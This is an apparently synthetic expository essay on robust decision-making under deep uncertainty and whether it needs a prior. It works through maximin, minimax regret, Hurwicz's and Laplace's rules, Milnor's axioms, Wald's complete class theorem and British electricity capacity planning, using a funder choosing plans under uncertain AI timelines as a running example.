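# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty, and whether it requires a distribution over possible futures

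## What is deep uncertainty, and what could it mean to need a distribution?

Robust decision-making is a family of methods for choosing a plan when nobody knows, or the people involved cannot agree, how likely the possible futures are. An analyst using these methods looks for a plan that does acceptably across many futures, including some that seem unlikely, whereas a conventional analyst looks for the plan that does best under a single forecast. Engineers and policy analysts use robust methods for water supply, infrastructure, defence and adaptation to climate change. Much of the work comes from two research centres, Deltares in the Netherlands and the RAND Corporation in the United States. RAND's method, called Robust Decision Making, tests plans by simulating how they perform in many futures.

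These methods face an old objection. Under standard decision theory, a rational person weighs each possible result by its probability. This requires a distribution, which is a list of the possible futures with probabilities that add up to one. Statisticians call a distribution held before learning the outcome a prior. On this view, planners who claim to manage without a distribution either have a prior and hide it, or choose blindly. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on which of at least three meanings "needing a distribution" has.

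### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The modern discussion usually starts with the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He thought that measuring uncertainty required a group of similar cases. A fire insurer cannot predict which houses will burn this year but can estimate from past records roughly how many in ten thousand will. The insurer can then pool the houses, so that many premiums pay for a few losses and little real uncertainty remains. A manufacturer launching an unfamiliar product has no such group to count or pool, because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique".

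Knight mostly accepted that people facing uncertainty still act on something like a probability. He wrote that when only a single case is at issue, the difference between risk and uncertainty does not affect conduct. People form an opinion, express it as so many successes in so many trials, and feel about it as they would about any other probability. He added that most decisions probably rest on opinions that, when scrutinised, become opinions about a probability, though the person deciding may never scrutinise them. One of his reservations was that hardly anyone treats a decision as wholly isolated unless a whole fortune or a life is at stake. But one-off decisions with everything at stake are just where people turn to robust methods, and by Knight's own reasoning his distinction should matter least to what one does in those cases, so his work supports robust methods less than his reputation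 suggests.

Later writers drew the distinction more strictly. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical study of robust methods, traces the best-known version to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who in 1957 sorted decisions into three kinds. Under certainty, each action leads to one outcome. Under risk, each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful". This last category does not allow for an opinion about the odds, which Knight's manufacturer had even without statistics.

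The term "deep uncertainty" belongs to this harder tradition. *Deep uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013), an encyclopedia entry by researchers who develop robust methods, sets out five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At Level 1, people admit that they are not quite sure but do not measure how unsure they are. At Level 2, they can put probabilities on the futures. At Level 3, they cannot give numbers but can still rank the futures by likelihood. At Level 4, they can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them, either because they know too little or because they disagree. At Level 5, "what is known is only that we do not know". Deep uncertainty covers Levels 4 and 5. The entry also adopts an older, broader RAND definition, under which uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links plans to results, the probabilities,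 or how to value the results.

The definition excludes a planner who can say that one future is likelier than another, even if she cannot put a number on either. Her uncertainty is Level 3, which is not deep. At Level 5, people cannot list the possible futures, so they can neither put a prior on them nor identify the worst one. Most of the dispute over distributions therefore concerns Level 4, where people can list the futures but cannot judge how likely they are.

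### A funder with three plans

Suppose a funder wants the arrival of transformative AI to go well and must commit a budget now. The choice depends on AI timelines, which Forethought's *Broad Timelines* defines as how long it will be before AI has truly transformative effects on the world. For simplicity, suppose there are only two possible futures: Early, in which transformative AI arrives within five years, and Late, in which it arrives after that.

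The funder has three plans. Sprint spends all the money on work that is useful immediately. Build spends it all on training people and founding institutions, which take years to mature. Hedge splits it between the two. The payoffs below measure how good each result would be by the funder's own standards. They are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and nothing about real AI policy follows from them.

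| Plan | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 |
| Hedge | 8 | 5 |
| Build | 2 | 14 |

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains that formal decision theory starts from a table like this one, with plans ("acts" to decision theorists) in the rows, futures ("states of the world") in the columns, and a result in every cell. Drawing up the table comes first and takes a good deal of judgement. The funder's single column for Early, for instance, combines an arrival next year with an arrival in year five, though Sprint would surely produce different results in each case. Helgeson observes that decision theorists offer little advice on this stage, while applied researchers on deep uncertainty give it most of their attention. That difference alone can cause the two groups to misunderstand each other, because a decision theorist looks in an applied paper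 for the rule that picks the best row, and often the paper doesn't have one.

If one plan did at least as well as the others in both columns, and better in one, the funder could choose it without considering the odds. But no plan here beats another in both columns. Sprint is best if AI comes Early and Build is best if it comes Late, so the funder needs more than the table to choose.

### The case for always having a prior

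According to orthodox theory, the funder's own degrees of belief already give her what she needs. In 1921, the year of Knight's book, John Maynard Keynes argued that most probabilities have no numerical value. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 with a way to measure them. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI comes Early and nothing otherwise. If the funder would be equally willing to buy or sell it at $30, her probability for Early is 0.3. This method needs no records of past cases, so it works even for the unique events that troubled Knight. Such a probability is subjective, because it measures one person's confidence, and another person may reasonably have a different one.

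Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the funder would pay $60 for the Early ticket and also $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI comes Late. A trader could sell her both for $120, pay out $100 whatever happened, and keep $20. Her two prices have to add up to $100, just as probabilities add up to one.

With a probability for each future, the funder can work out the expected utility of each plan, which is its average payoff with each future weighted by its probability. At an even chance of Early and Late:

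- Sprint: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- Hedge: ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5
- Build: ½ × 2 + ½ × 14 = 8

Build has the highest average, so a funder who holds these odds should choose Build. That result depends on the even chance, which is not a neutral way to represent knowing nothing. An equally ignorant funder who divided the future into three periods (within five years, five to fifteen years, and later) and gave each an equal chance would give Early one chance in three.

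The statistician Leonard Savage gave the orthodox position its standard form in 1954. He laid down conditions that a rational person's preferences among plans should meet. One is that, given any two plans, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another, which the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* singles out, is the sure-thing principle. If two plans give the same result when AI comes Late, the funder should rank them only by what they give when it comes Early, whatever the shared Late result is. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses exactly as if she were maximising expected utility with one particular probability distribution and one scale of utility. In the second edition of his book, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage reported that a number of statisticians shared such views and suggested calling them "personalists".

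Savage assumed an orderly pattern of preferences and derived probabilities from it, rather than assuming that people consult probabilities and then choose. So his result has force only for someone who accepts his conditions on preferences. Deep uncertainty most challenges the condition that she can compare any two plans. A funder might buy the Early ticket at any price up to $20, sell it at $50 or more, and decline to trade in between. If her prices for the Late ticket are consistent with these, no trader can make a sure profit from her, yet she has no single probability for Early. An orthodox theorist will answer that she can refuse a bet but must still do something with her budget, since leaving it in the bank is also a plan. She does have to choose, but a forced choice need not reveal a settled preference.

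In *Savage Revisited*, Glenn Shafer (1986) argued that an expected-utility analysis is merely an argument that compares the problem at hand to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. He held that this comparison is sometimes convincing, but that sometimes other arguments are better. This seems right as far as it goes, so the funder who declines to state odds has not thereby made a mistake in logic, and the analyst who wants them has to explain why her problem is enough like roulette.

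The orthodox answer also doesn't cover disagreement between people. Ramsey and Savage wrote about one person's beliefs, but half of the definition of deep uncertainty is about parties who cannot agree. If seven trustees each have their own coherent prior, the board still has no shared prior. Someone would have to average the trustees' opinions or outvote some of them, and Savage's conditions don't specify how, because they apply only to a single person's preferences.

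### Three claims in one

Someone who tells the funder "you need a distribution" may be making a claim about description, about procedure or about practice.

The descriptive claim is that an observer can describe any sensible choice as if it came from a prior. If the funder picks Build, she acts as if she thought Early and Late equally likely, even if she never considered how likely they were. This is the claim closest to Savage, and to refute it, one would need a sensible choice, or a sensible pattern of choices, that no single prior would justify. Because one choice usually fits a range of priors, it takes a rich enough pattern of choices to narrow the range to one. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry about robust methods, that a measure of a plan's robustness may turn out to be a probability measure of the kind that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think the worry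 may be answerable. Even if it isn't, a description supplied after the choice doesn't help the funder make it.

The more demanding procedural claim is that a decision-maker must state a prior before she chooses, and then calculate. People who think that experienced decision-makers choose well by judgement, and leave others to reconstruct the probabilities, can accept the descriptive claim but reject this one. The order of work also matters. Helgeson describes a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply greater Boston, in which the analysts began with a plan (leave the system as it is) and a target (a 95% chance of meeting all demand in any given year). They then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the plan would miss the target. This sorted every possible climate into two classes, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Only then did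 they need to ask climate scientists how likely each class was, and a fuzzy assessment might do. The analysts still needed some information about probability, but they did not need a full distribution over future climates at the outset.

The practical claim is that nobody can follow the advice to be robust without a rough sense of the odds. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) attacked the modelling behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, and advised readers to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty instead. A commenter replied that such plans are hard to carry out without at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities are.

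This claim requires much less than the procedural one, since a vague idea of likelihood is not a distribution, but in one way it threatens robust methods more, because it concerns whether they work at all in practice. The obvious reason to believe it is that a plan has to be robust against something. The funder's table leaves out a future in which war destroys the chip factories next spring and one in which transformative AI never comes, presumably because she thought them too unlikely or too remote to matter. RAND's own researchers speak of plans that do reasonably well across a wide range of "plausible" scenarios, and calling a scenario plausible is a judgment about its likelihood. A defender can reply that deciding which futures are plausible requires far less than weighting each of them. But under the 2013 definition, a planner who can even rank futures by likelihood is not deeply uncertain.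 So if robust planning does need a rough sense of which futures are likelier, the people who manage to do it were never deeply uncertain in the strict sense.

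## How do you choose a plan without using probabilities?

Several rules select a plan from a table of payoffs like the funder's without an estimate of how likely each future is. The best known are maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and Laplace's rule. If the funder can follow one of them, she does not have to state a prior before she chooses, and the procedural claim is false as it stands. But the rules do not all select the same plan from her three, and a change that looks irrelevant can alter which plan each rule selects.

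### Four rules on the funder's table

Under the maximin rule, you choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule by treating the decision as a game against an opponent who sees the player's plan and then picks the future that gives that plan its lowest payoff. Sprint's worst payoff is 0 and Build's is 2, while Hedge's payoff is at least 5 in every future, so you would choose Hedge.

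Minimax regret comes from a paper Savage published in 1951, three years before he argued for always having a prior. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best plan for that future. If AI comes Early, the best plan is Sprint, with a payoff of 10, so Hedge has a regret of 2 and Build a regret of 8. If AI comes Late, the best plan is Build, with a payoff of 14, so Hedge has a regret of 9 and Sprint a regret of 14. The rule therefore picks Build, whose largest regret is 8.

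The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he published it in 1951 in a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission, an American centre for economic research. The decision-maker sets a number α between 0 and 1, which textbooks call the coefficient of optimism, and scores each plan as α times its best payoff plus (1 − α) times its worst. Hedge scores 5 + 3α and Build scores 2 + 12α, so Hedge ranks first when α is below one third, and Build ranks first when α is above it. Sprint scores 10α, which is always less than Build's score.

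Under Laplace's rule, you give every future the same weight and choose the plan with the highest average. This is the even-chance calculation from before, and it leads to Build.

| Plan | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Hurwicz score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 14 | 10α | 5 |
| Hedge | 5 | 9 | 5 + 3α | 6.5 |
| Build | 2 | 8 | 2 + 12α | 8 |

Maximin uses only the lowest payoff in each row. Suppose the funder adds a future called War, in which a world war wrecks everything and the payoffs are −99 for Sprint and −100 for both Hedge and Build. Maximin now picks Sprint. She gains one point in a future where her choice hardly matters, but if AI comes Late she gets 5 points less than with Hedge and 14 less than with Build. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe how the same thing could happen in energy planning.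 If British homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds. A planner who applied the worst-case rule to total costs would let the cost of that infrastructure affect the number of power stations, although the two are unrelated.

Minimax regret avoids this. In War the largest regret is 1, so the new column has no effect and the rule still picks Build. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two futures and three plans, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The plan with the smallest worst cost had an average cost of 0.343, and the minimax-regret plan had 0.329. This advantage is modest, and the average weights the two futures equally, so Laplace's rule would by construction do at least as well as either.

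Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst payoffs in each row, so a plan that pays 14 in one future and 0 in ninety-nine others scores the same as a plan that pays 14 in ninety-nine futures and 0 in one. The funder also has to set α, and her choice of plan depends on whether it is above or below one third. She can't get α from her beliefs about timelines, because it is not the probability of either future. It is the weight on each plan's best payoff, which comes in Early for Hedge and in Late for Build.

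### When a rejected plan changes the choice

Suppose a colleague suggests Crash, a more extreme Sprint that pays 12 if AI comes Early and −2 if it comes Late. Crash raises the best Early payoff from 10 to 12, so the Early regret of every other plan goes up by 2. Build's largest regret rises from 8 to 10, while Hedge's largest regret is in the Late column and stays at 9. Crash has a regret of 16, so minimax regret doesn't select it, but adding it to the list changes the choice from Build to Hedge, even though the payoffs of those two plans haven't changed.

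Under minimax regret, adding or removing a plan that nobody picks can change the choice among the others. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls this a "dubious property", and economists call it a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and Laplace's rule all satisfy that condition, because each scores a plan using only that plan's own outcomes.

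Menu dependence matters most when the people who propose the options care which one wins. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a plan is the single best one in at least one future, adding a suitable dummy option can always make it the minimax-regret choice. Sprint, for example, has the largest regret of the three plans, but a supporter could propose a wild scheme that yields 25 if AI comes Early and −10 if it comes Late. The largest regrets would then be 15 for Sprint, 17 for Hedge, 23 for Build and 24 for the scheme, making Sprint the minimax-regret choice. The supporter would have to persuade the funder that the scheme was a real option, but would never have to carry it out.

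The same problem arises when a planner chooses a set of projects, even if nobody is manipulating the list. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are additive. Minimax regret selects only Y when all three are on the list, but selects X and Y when Z is removed. Whether X is chosen therefore depends on a project that the planner rejects either way. Pairwise comparisons can even be circular. If three plans pay (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) in three futures, then under minimax regret the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

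Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median plan in each future instead of the best one, since a single extravagant proposal affects the median much less. This makes the rule harder to manipulate, but a plan's score still depends on which other plans are on the list.

### How finely to divide the future

Laplace's rule has no trouble with Crash. Its weakness, already noted for the even chance, is that the weights depend on how the funder divides the future. If she splits Early into an arrival within two years and an arrival in years three to five, with the same payoffs in both, the averages become 6.67 for Sprint, 7 for Hedge and 6 for Build, and the choice moves from Build to Hedge.

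To justify equal weights, you need a natural way to divide the future, and in planning there usually isn't one. In *Decision making for future energy systems*, a 2020 report for the British energy regulator Ofgem, Dent, French and Zachary point out that planners' scenarios may overlap and almost certainly leave out some possibilities. Equal weights on such scenarios are therefore hard to interpret as probabilities.

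The other three rules pass this test, because copying a column changes neither the best and worst payoffs nor the regrets. They are less reliable when the new columns differ. Suppose the funder gave Hedge a payoff of 5 in Late by averaging a mild version, where its payoff is 9, and a harsh version, where it is 1. If she splits Late into these two versions, and the other plans have the same payoffs in both, Hedge's worst payoff drops to 1 and maximin switches to Build.

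She had to weigh the mild version against the harsh one to write down that 5. So the numbers in a table may already depend on probabilities, even if the rule applied to them uses none. Dent and colleagues recommend using probabilities this way for whatever is uncertain within a scenario, and making separate scenarios out of the uncertainties that nobody can put numbers on.

### Why a better rule will not fix all of this

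The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND study that appeared in a book in 1954, asked which reasonable requirements each rule satisfies. He listed ten. All four rules satisfy six of them:

- The rule ranks all the plans in a consistent order.
- The labels and order of the plans and futures make no difference (symmetry).
- A plan that pays more in every future ranks higher.
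- The ranking does not flip when payoffs approach a limit.
- Changing the scale on which the funder measures payoffs makes no difference.
- A new plan does not reorder the old ones if, in every future, some old plan is at least as good.

They part company over the other four.

| Requirement | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new plan never reorders the old ones | yes | yes | no | yes |
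| Adding the same amount to every plan in one future changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Listing a future twice changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The average of two equally good plans is never worse than either | yes | no | yes | yes |

Maximin's failure in the second row is another form of the War problem. If a windfall adds 10 to every payoff in the Late column, the worst payoffs become 10, 8 and 2, and maximin switches from Hedge to Sprint.

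Milnor proved that no rule can satisfy all ten. A small example shows the conflict. Suppose plan A scores 3 in the first future and 0 in the second, while plan B scores 0 and 3. Swapping the labels of both the plans and the futures gives the same table, so A and B tie by symmetry. If we list the first future twice, A scores (3, 3, 0) and B scores (0, 0, 3). They still tie if listing a future twice doesn't affect the ranking.

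But compare A with a plan whose payoffs are (2, 3, 1). If adding the same amount to a whole column doesn't change the ranking, neither does subtracting it. Subtracting what the two plans have in common leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which tie by symmetry. Moving a point from one future to another therefore never changes a plan's rank, whatever other plans are on the list. Such moves turn A into (2, 2, 2) and B into (1, 1, 1). A then has a higher payoff in every future, so it must rank above B and cannot also tie with it.

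The proof relies on symmetry, the strong assumption that the funder has no reason to treat Early and Late differently. If she has a prior, she rejects symmetry and can keep the rest, because when she lists a future twice, the two copies share its probability. Without a prior, she has to give something up. If she insists on the first two rows of the table, consistent ranking, symmetry, and the rule that a plan with higher payoffs in every future is better, she ends up with Laplace's equal weights, which closely resemble a prior.

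### Defending menu dependence

Some requirement has to be given up, and a supporter of minimax regret can say that the ban on menu dependence is the smallest loss. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, works out what the rule's users are committed to. Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms in his system, and any rule that satisfies all eight must be minimax regret. Stoye replaces the general ban on menu dependence with a narrower one that applies in two cases, where a new plan can change the choice only by being chosen itself. The first is when no plan's payoff depends on which future occurs. The second is when, in every future, some existing plan is at least as good as the new one. A plan that paid the funder 9 and 1 would fall under the second case and leave her choice unchanged. Crash does not fall under it, because its 12 is higher than any other plan's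 payoff if AI comes Early.

So minimax regret responds only to rejected plans that raise the best payoff available in some future. A supporter can argue that this information is relevant. Once Crash is an option, choosing Build means passing up 10 points if AI comes Early, instead of 8. That matters to people who will be judged afterwards by what they could have done. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected politicians for this reason, and add that RAND's analysts use it often.

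Stoye goes further and treats menu dependence as how an observer can tell that a chooser lacks a single set of odds. Anderson and Zachary reach a similar result. They consider rules that score plans by a continuous function of their regrets, where more regret never improves the score and the list has at least three plans. Any such rule without menu dependence amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. Averaging regrets under fixed odds doesn't cause menu dependence. At even odds the funder's average regrets are 7, 5.5 and 4, which rank her plans in the same order as the average payoffs. The menu starts to matter when she looks at the largest regret instead of the average.

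This weakens the complaint about menu dependence. Someone who uses regret can avoid menu dependence only by adopting probabilities, and a funder who believes she has none can reasonably decline to do so. But this defence doesn't address where the options come from, and it doesn't help a planner whose bidders choose them.

### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

Dent and colleagues know of very few practical applications of any of these rules except minimax regret and equal weights. They suspect that the others survive because they make easy exercises for students. The main exception is minimax regret, which British energy planners call least worst regret and have used for years to decide how much generating capacity to buy.

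The system operator has to recommend a capacity figure several years before the winter in question. If the figure is too low, people lose power, and if it is too high, consumers pay for idle plant. Zachary reworked the 2015 report on the winter of 2019–20. The operator, then National Grid, had five main scenarios and fourteen variants called "sensitivities". It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and put the cost of each extra megawatt of capacity at £49,000 a year. It used probabilities to estimate the expected shortfall at every level of capacity within each scenario, but didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves.

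Zachary calculates that least worst regret gives 47.8 gigawatts. (The official figure was 47.9 because National Grid considered only nineteen possible amounts.) Two of the nineteen scenarios determine this number, a low-demand variant and a cold-winter variant, and neither is among the five main scenarios. National Grid could have altered the other seventeen without changing the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than these two.

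Zachary proves that this always happens when the decision is a single number on a continuous scale and the cost curves are convex (bowl-shaped, with no second dip). Each scenario then has a bowl-shaped regret curve, lowest at the capacity that suits that scenario best. As the planner buys more capacity, regret falls in the high-demand scenarios and rises in the low-demand ones. The largest regret is smallest where the highest falling curve crosses the highest rising curve, so only those two scenarios determine how much to buy.

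For capacity he also derives a formula. Suppose the cost of buying capacity x in scenario i is roughly b<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−λx</sup> + cx, where b<sub>i</sub> measures how severe the risk of shortage is in that scenario, λ how fast extra capacity reduces it, and c the price of capacity. Then the least-worst-regret amount is

x = (1/λ) × ln [ λ(b<sub>high</sub> − b<sub>low</sub>) / c(ln b<sub>high</sub> − ln b<sub>low</sub>) ]

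The formula uses only the highest and lowest values of b. When these are far apart, the answer is closer to the best choice for the high-risk scenario than to the best choice for the low-risk one.

Anderson and Zachary extend the result to decisions about several quantities at once. With n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, again assuming well-behaved cost curves. The result does not hold for yes-or-no decisions. They give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes which projects the rule approves.

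None of this did much harm in 2015. Zachary found that equal weights on the five main scenarios would have given 47.7 gigawatts, and equal weights on all nineteen would have given 48.0, both close to the least worst regret answer of 47.8. Probabilities of 0.68 on the low-demand variant and 0.32 on the cold one would also have given 47.8. He attributes the agreement to the regret curves having nearly the same shape and the scenarios being spread fairly evenly. The case is therefore poor evidence that least worst regret gives bad answers, but it does show which scenarios the answer depends on, and an analyst can change that answer by adding one outlandish scenario.

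In 2016, Zachary advised planners to identify the two extreme scenarios and consider carefully whether they are reasonable. By 2020, in the report for Ofgem, he and his co-authors were "very uncomfortable" with the claim that the method is objective. They argued that beliefs about which scenarios are likelier matter, and that planners often rely on them implicitly when deciding which scenarios to include. They recommended a set of core scenarios for finding good plans, a set of less likely, extreme ones for testing them, and tools that let decision-makers try out different probabilities. They thought no automatic rule could replace judgement. Anderson and Zachary later proposed a formal version in which the planner states only that each extreme scenario is less likely than the core scenario it belongs to. Even a planner who can say only this much is no longer deeply uncertain in the strict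 sense.

The critics broadly agree that what a planner saves by not assigning probabilities, she mostly spends on deciding which extremes belong on the list.

Network planners have gone further than capacity planners in giving up least worst regret. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which took over National Grid's role, commissioned a review of how it chooses new transmission lines. The review, by Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) in *CSNP*, scored four methods against NESO's requirements. Least worst regret came second to robust Bayesian analysis, in which the planner gives each scenario a probability and then checks whether the choice survives other plausible probabilities. Dent and Zachary co-wrote the review, so it is not a new, independent judgment. NESO also had a practical reason to look for an alternative, because it is moving to a single pathway for the nearer term,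 and with only one scenario there are no regrets to compare.

Least worst regret is still used for capacity, with an adjustment. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) supports a target of 5.0 gigawatts for the auction held one year ahead of the winter of 2027–28. That figure includes 0.4 gigawatts that NESO added to the least-worst-regret result to keep supplies about as secure as ministers had accepted in earlier years. The panel says the addition was needed because NESO's modelling now relies more on simulated risks and feeds fewer scenarios and sensitivities into the regret calculation. It calls the addition ad hoc and asks NESO to explain how the method will become fully probabilistic.

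## Does a rule without probabilities act as if it had a prior?

A rule without probabilities often acts as if it had a prior, but the funder need not believe that prior. The main result behind the descriptive claim is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not best under any prior, there is one that is best under some prior and does at least as well in every future. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) treated the finite case, which includes the funder's, in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*.

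### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose there are finitely many futures and plans, and the funder can mix the plans. If no mixture of the other plans does better than a given plan in every future, then that plan is best under at least one prior. This is an as-if prior, since it justifies choosing the plan whether or not the funder holds it.

The funder could mix plans by splitting her budget, provided that a plan given a share of the money earns the same share of its payoff. Hedge's two halves must then raise each other's payoff, because splitting the money three to one between Sprint and Build would match Hedge's 8 in Early but pay only 3.5 in Late. She could also choose a plan by lottery, which would make her payoff in each future an average over the possible picks.

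The proof is easiest to see on a graph, where each plan is a point with its Early payoff on the horizontal axis and its Late payoff on the vertical axis. Sprint, Hedge and Build are the corners of a triangle, and every way of splitting the budget is a point on or inside it. For any point P in the triangle, payoffs are higher in both futures in the region above and to the right of P. If the triangle doesn't reach into that region, a straight line through P separates the triangle from the region. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region.

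The steepness of the line gives a ratio of probabilities. A drop of 1.5 for every step across means that one point of payoff in Early is worth 1.5 in Late, which is how a funder would trade them off if she gave Early a probability of 0.6 and Late 0.4. Under that prior, all points on the line have the same expected payoff and no point in the triangle has a higher one, so P is among the best. If P is not best under any prior, no such line exists. The triangle then reaches into the region, and any point where it does is a mixture that beats P in both futures. The same argument works for any finite number of futures, with what *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls a supporting hyperplane in place of the line.

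The result is weaker when there are infinitely many possible futures, as there would be if transformative AI could arrive on any date, however distant. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) points out that in such cases the procedures that are best under a prior generally do not form a complete class, and that Wald had to add limits of these procedures to restore the result.

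### The prior behind the funder's split

Suppose the funder puts a share h of her budget into Hedge and the rest into Build. Her payoff is 2 + 6h if AI comes Early and 14 − 9h if it comes Late, so her regret is 8 − 6h in Early and 9h in Late. Moving money into Hedge lowers her regret in Early and raises it in Late, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at h = 8/15. Under minimax regret, she therefore puts 8/15 of her budget into Hedge and 7/15 into Build, and her regret is 4.8 in both futures. When she had to choose a single plan, her best choice by this rule was Build, with a largest regret of 8.

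A prior that justifies this split must make Hedge and Build equally good. Moving the whole budget from Build to Hedge gains 6 points in Early and loses 9 in Late, and these balance when Early has a probability of 0.6. Hedge and Build then both have an expected payoff of 6.8, compared with 6 for Sprint.

This is also the least favourable prior, the one under which the funder's best expected payoff is lowest. If Early has a probability of 0.5, she can get an expected payoff of 8 from Build. At 0.7 she can get 7.1 from Hedge. At 0.6 she can get only 6.8, the lowest for any prior. Her lowest achievable average regret is also highest at 0.6, where it is 4.8. So adding some Sprint would not help, because a split with a regret below 4.8 in both futures would also have an average regret below 4.8 at 0.6, and no split achieves that.

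Maximin leads to a different split under the same prior. The funder's payoffs in the two futures are equal when she puts 4/5 of her budget in Hedge and 1/5 in Build (h = 4/5), so she chooses that split and gets 6.8 in either future.

| Rule | Hedge | Build | Payoff if Early | Payoff if Late | Regret if Early | Regret if Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 8/15 | 7/15 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
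| Maximin | 4/5 | 1/5 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

At 0.6, both splits have an expected payoff of 6.8, as do Hedge alone, Build alone and every other split between them. The prior is compatible with each rule's choice but doesn't explain it, because someone who held these odds would have no reason to prefer one split to another, or to split at all. The maximin funder strictly prefers its split to either option alone, whereas an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to all of its ingredients (Battigalli, 2024, *Notes on Expected Utility and Uncertainty Aversion*).

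Kuzmics (2017) argues in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that people who follow Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but they always choose as if they were maximising it, even when they use the minimax rule.

Planning also has a result of this kind. Anderson and Zachary cite a 2020 result by Shapiro and Kleywegt that if planners can choose any quantity in a continuous range and the cost curves are bowl-shaped, some set of probabilities justifies the minimax plan. In British capacity planning, for example, the probabilities that reproduced the least-worst-regret figure for 2019–20 were an as-if prior that National Grid never needed to hold.

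### A compromise that no prior supports

The theorem can fail when the funder has to choose one plan and can't split between them. If a worse compromise that pays 5 in both futures replaces Hedge, maximin picks it, because its worst payoff is higher than Sprint's or Build's. But an even split of Sprint and Build would pay 6 in Early and 7 in Late, so its expected payoff is at least 6 under any prior. Either Sprint or Build must then have an expected payoff at least that high, so no prior makes the compromise the best plan.

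Minimax regret picks Build in this case, but it can make the same mistake. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three futures in which the plans cost (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0). These costs are also the regrets, so minimax regret picks the first plan, whose largest regret is 4. An even split of the other two would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is less than the first plan in every future, so no weights on the futures would lead to the first plan. The example therefore also counters the suggestion that minimax must come close to weighting all scenarios equally because it treats them alike.

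If the funder can divide her money, the flat compromise is a mistake. Under maximin, she would put 6/11 in Sprint and 5/11 in Build, for a payoff of about 6.4 in both futures. Planners who want robustness are drawn to middle options, so it is worth checking whether a mix of the extremes would beat the middle one in every future, and this can be done without probabilities.

If the budget is indivisible, she might toss a coin between Sprint and Build. Her expected payoff would then be 6 in Early and 7 in Late, but she would actually get 10 or 2 in Early and 0 or 14 in Late. She would also have to bind herself to the result. If the coin came up for Sprint, a maximin funder would want to switch to the compromise, because Sprint's worst payoff is 0. Battigalli makes irreversible commitment a condition of mixing for this reason. It also matters whether she thinks tossing a coin protects her. *Preferences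 for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) treats this as a subjective belief that people may or may not hold, and shows how to identify it from their preferences over sets of options.

A funder who can neither split nor commit to a coin toss is therefore a counterexample to the descriptive claim, because no prior justifies her choice of the compromise. One can call that choice too cautious, but neither of the other plans open to her beats it in both futures.

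### Raising the stakes

We can triple every Early payoff in the original table, perhaps because the funder has learned that success would matter more if AI came soon. She has learned nothing about when AI will come.

| Plan | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 30 | 0 |
| Hedge | 24 | 5 |
| Build | 6 | 14 |

With a divisible budget, minimax regret now puts 8/9 in Hedge and 1/9 in Build, with a regret of 8 in both futures. Moving the whole budget from Build to Hedge gains 18 points in Early, up from 6, and still loses 9 in Late. The expected gain and loss are equal when Early has a probability of one third. So the least favourable prior's probability of Early has dropped from 0.6 to one third without any new evidence about timelines. Tripling the stakes in Early cut the odds on Early to a third, from 3:2 to 1:2.

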